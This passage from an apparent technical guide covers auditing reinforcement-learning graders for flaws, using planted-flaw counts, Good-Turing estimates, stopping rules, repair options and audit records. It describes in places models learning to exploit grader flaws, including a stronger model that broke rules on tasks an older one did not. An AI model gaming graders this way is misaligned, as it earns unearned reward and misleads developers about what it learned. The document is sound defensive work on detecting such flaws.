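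As with Mills's bugs, the estimate is too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. If reviewers catch 70% of planted flaws but only 35% of real ones, there are 100 real flaws, and 65 remain instead of 15. Reviewers would still catch 14 of the 20 planted flaws, so that count can't be used to detect the error.

Programmers who plant small faults to judge their tests assume that real faults are small departures from a correct program, and that tests that find simple faults also find more complex ones (Pezzè and Young, 2007). Many grader flaws don't fit the first assumption, because they come from a check that nobody thought to write. A careful reader can spot a number deliberately changed in an answer key, but that doesn't show much about whether the reader would notice that the tests never count payment requests.

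Real flaws make better test material. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) note that suitable programs with real faults are hard to find and prepare for experiments. An audit team, however, can put back flaws it has already repaired, as in the test of overlap estimates. It should choose a mix of false accepts and false rejects, and include some missing checks. It must keep the altered copies out of training.

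### Counting flaws seen only once

Good-Turing estimation asks how likely the next observation is to reveal something new. Suppose reviewers draw 200 rollouts at random from the training log and find 30 wrong rewards, caused by 12 different flaws. Five of these flaws appear only once. The estimated share of rewards affected by flaws that nobody has seen yet is

flaws seen exactly once / rollouts checked = 5/200 = 2.5%

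Reviewers could easily have missed a flaw that appeared only once, so finding many of these suggests that they missed others. At ten minutes per rollout, this check takes 33 hours. The team could stop when the result falls below a set limit.

Marcel Böhme brought the method to software testing in *STADS* (2018), where he applied it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another large numbers of generated inputs. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the method to reports from people testing software before release. They show that the estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true probability of meeting an undiscovered defect.

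The estimate can still be too low for any one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true probability 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 57% of samples. All their tests used simulated data. The method also needs a record of every encounter with a defect. A list with one entry per defect would give an estimate of 100%, because every defect would appear exactly once.

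The estimate can be too low when the search adapts to what it finds. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs, because the chance of reaching a particular error rises over time. A model learning to exploit graders presents a similar problem, so the 2.5% applies only to the version of the model that produced the rollouts. A count from targeted reviews is also weak evidence about the whole set.

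The estimate can also be too high when discoveries come in groups. If one badly built task reveals five new flaws, it adds five to the count of flaws seen once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) instead count the samples that contain at least one such discovery. In their fuzzing tests, a tester who relied on the ordinary estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

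### Combining the rules

Some teams require several conditions at once. The researchers behind *The AI risk repository*, a catalogue of risks from AI, aimed to keep screening documents until four conditions held, following *The SAFE procedure*:

- They had found all the key papers.
- They had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
- They had screened more than 10% of all records.
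- The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

Extra conditions can delay stopping, but they don't help with flaws that every check misses. The decision to stop the audit should be based on the fresh random sample, because that sample doesn't rely on the ranking or on new finds becoming rare. Poor results on planted flaws, or a high share of flaws seen only once, are reasons to continue even if the sample looks clean.

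### Fix, drop, use less or review again

When shared code has a flaw, repairing it is usually the best response. At the prices Barber and Denain report, the 400 spreadsheet tasks cost between $80,000 and $800,000, and correcting one script makes them all usable again. Before the tasks return to training, the team should test the new grader on work it should accept and work it should reject, and have someone other than the repairer read the grader's code.

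The team should drop a task family if it can't find a dependable way to grade it, or if each task needs its own time-consuming repair. It should first check what else teaches the same skill, since dropping the only spreadsheet family would leave the model with no spreadsheet practice.

Giving a task family less weight in training is a weaker remedy. Cutting the spreadsheet tasks from 500 rollouts each to 100 would reduce their share of all rewards from 26% to 7%. This is reasonable if the grader makes occasional random errors, but risky if the model can exploit the flaw at will, because even a rarely triggered defect can then ruin training.

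More review is worthwhile when the result could still change the decision. If the fresh sample of 70 contains 3 flawed tasks, the plausible flaw rate ranges from 1.5% to 12%, which spans the 5% limit. If the team has no hours left, it can postpone training on the families with the least certain flaw rates and train on the rest.

### When an audit expires

An audit applies to particular tasks, graders and models. If someone changes a grader, or a library or judging model the grader depends on, the earlier reviews no longer cover the tasks that use that grader. The team can detect most such changes by saving a hash of each file and checking the files against their saved hashes before every run.

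New tasks need their own random sample. If a supplier adds 500 tasks, the team can treat them as a separate stratum and keep its results for the original 6,000. It should also run its existing searches for known flaws on the new tasks.

A stronger model can make an audit out of date even if every file stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, broke the rules on many tasks that an older model had passed without breaking them. The old estimate of flaws that people can recognise may still hold, but the evidence about what models can exploit does not. Before training a stronger model, the team should let it attack the graders that earlier models failed to exploit, and should read a random sample of its accepted rollouts.

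### What the audit record should contain

Published reviews often don't report how the reviewers decided when to stop reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews that used software to exclude documents nobody had read. Of these, 57 didn't state their stopping rule, and only seven discussed the biases or limitations of excluding documents this way. Callaghan and colleagues recommend stating the target and the level of confidence that it was reached, even when a review stops because the money has run out.

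For another person to judge the audit, the record should contain:

- the exact versions of the tasks, graders and models, and any tasks the team left out
- the definition of a flaw, and whether the totals count flaws, flawed tasks or wrong rewards
- how the team chose each task, including its probability of selection and the random seed
- every review, including those that found nothing, with the reviewer, the time spent and the evidence for each flaw
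- the separate lists from double reviews, the rule for matching them, and any doubtful matches
- the planted flaws, where they came from, and which ones reviewers found
- the stopping rule and limit, when the team set them, each time it checked them, and any later changes
- the estimates with their ranges, before and after allowing for missed flaws
- each repair and its retest, and each family the team dropped or used less
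- the kinds of flaw that nobody looked for, and the changes that would require a new audit
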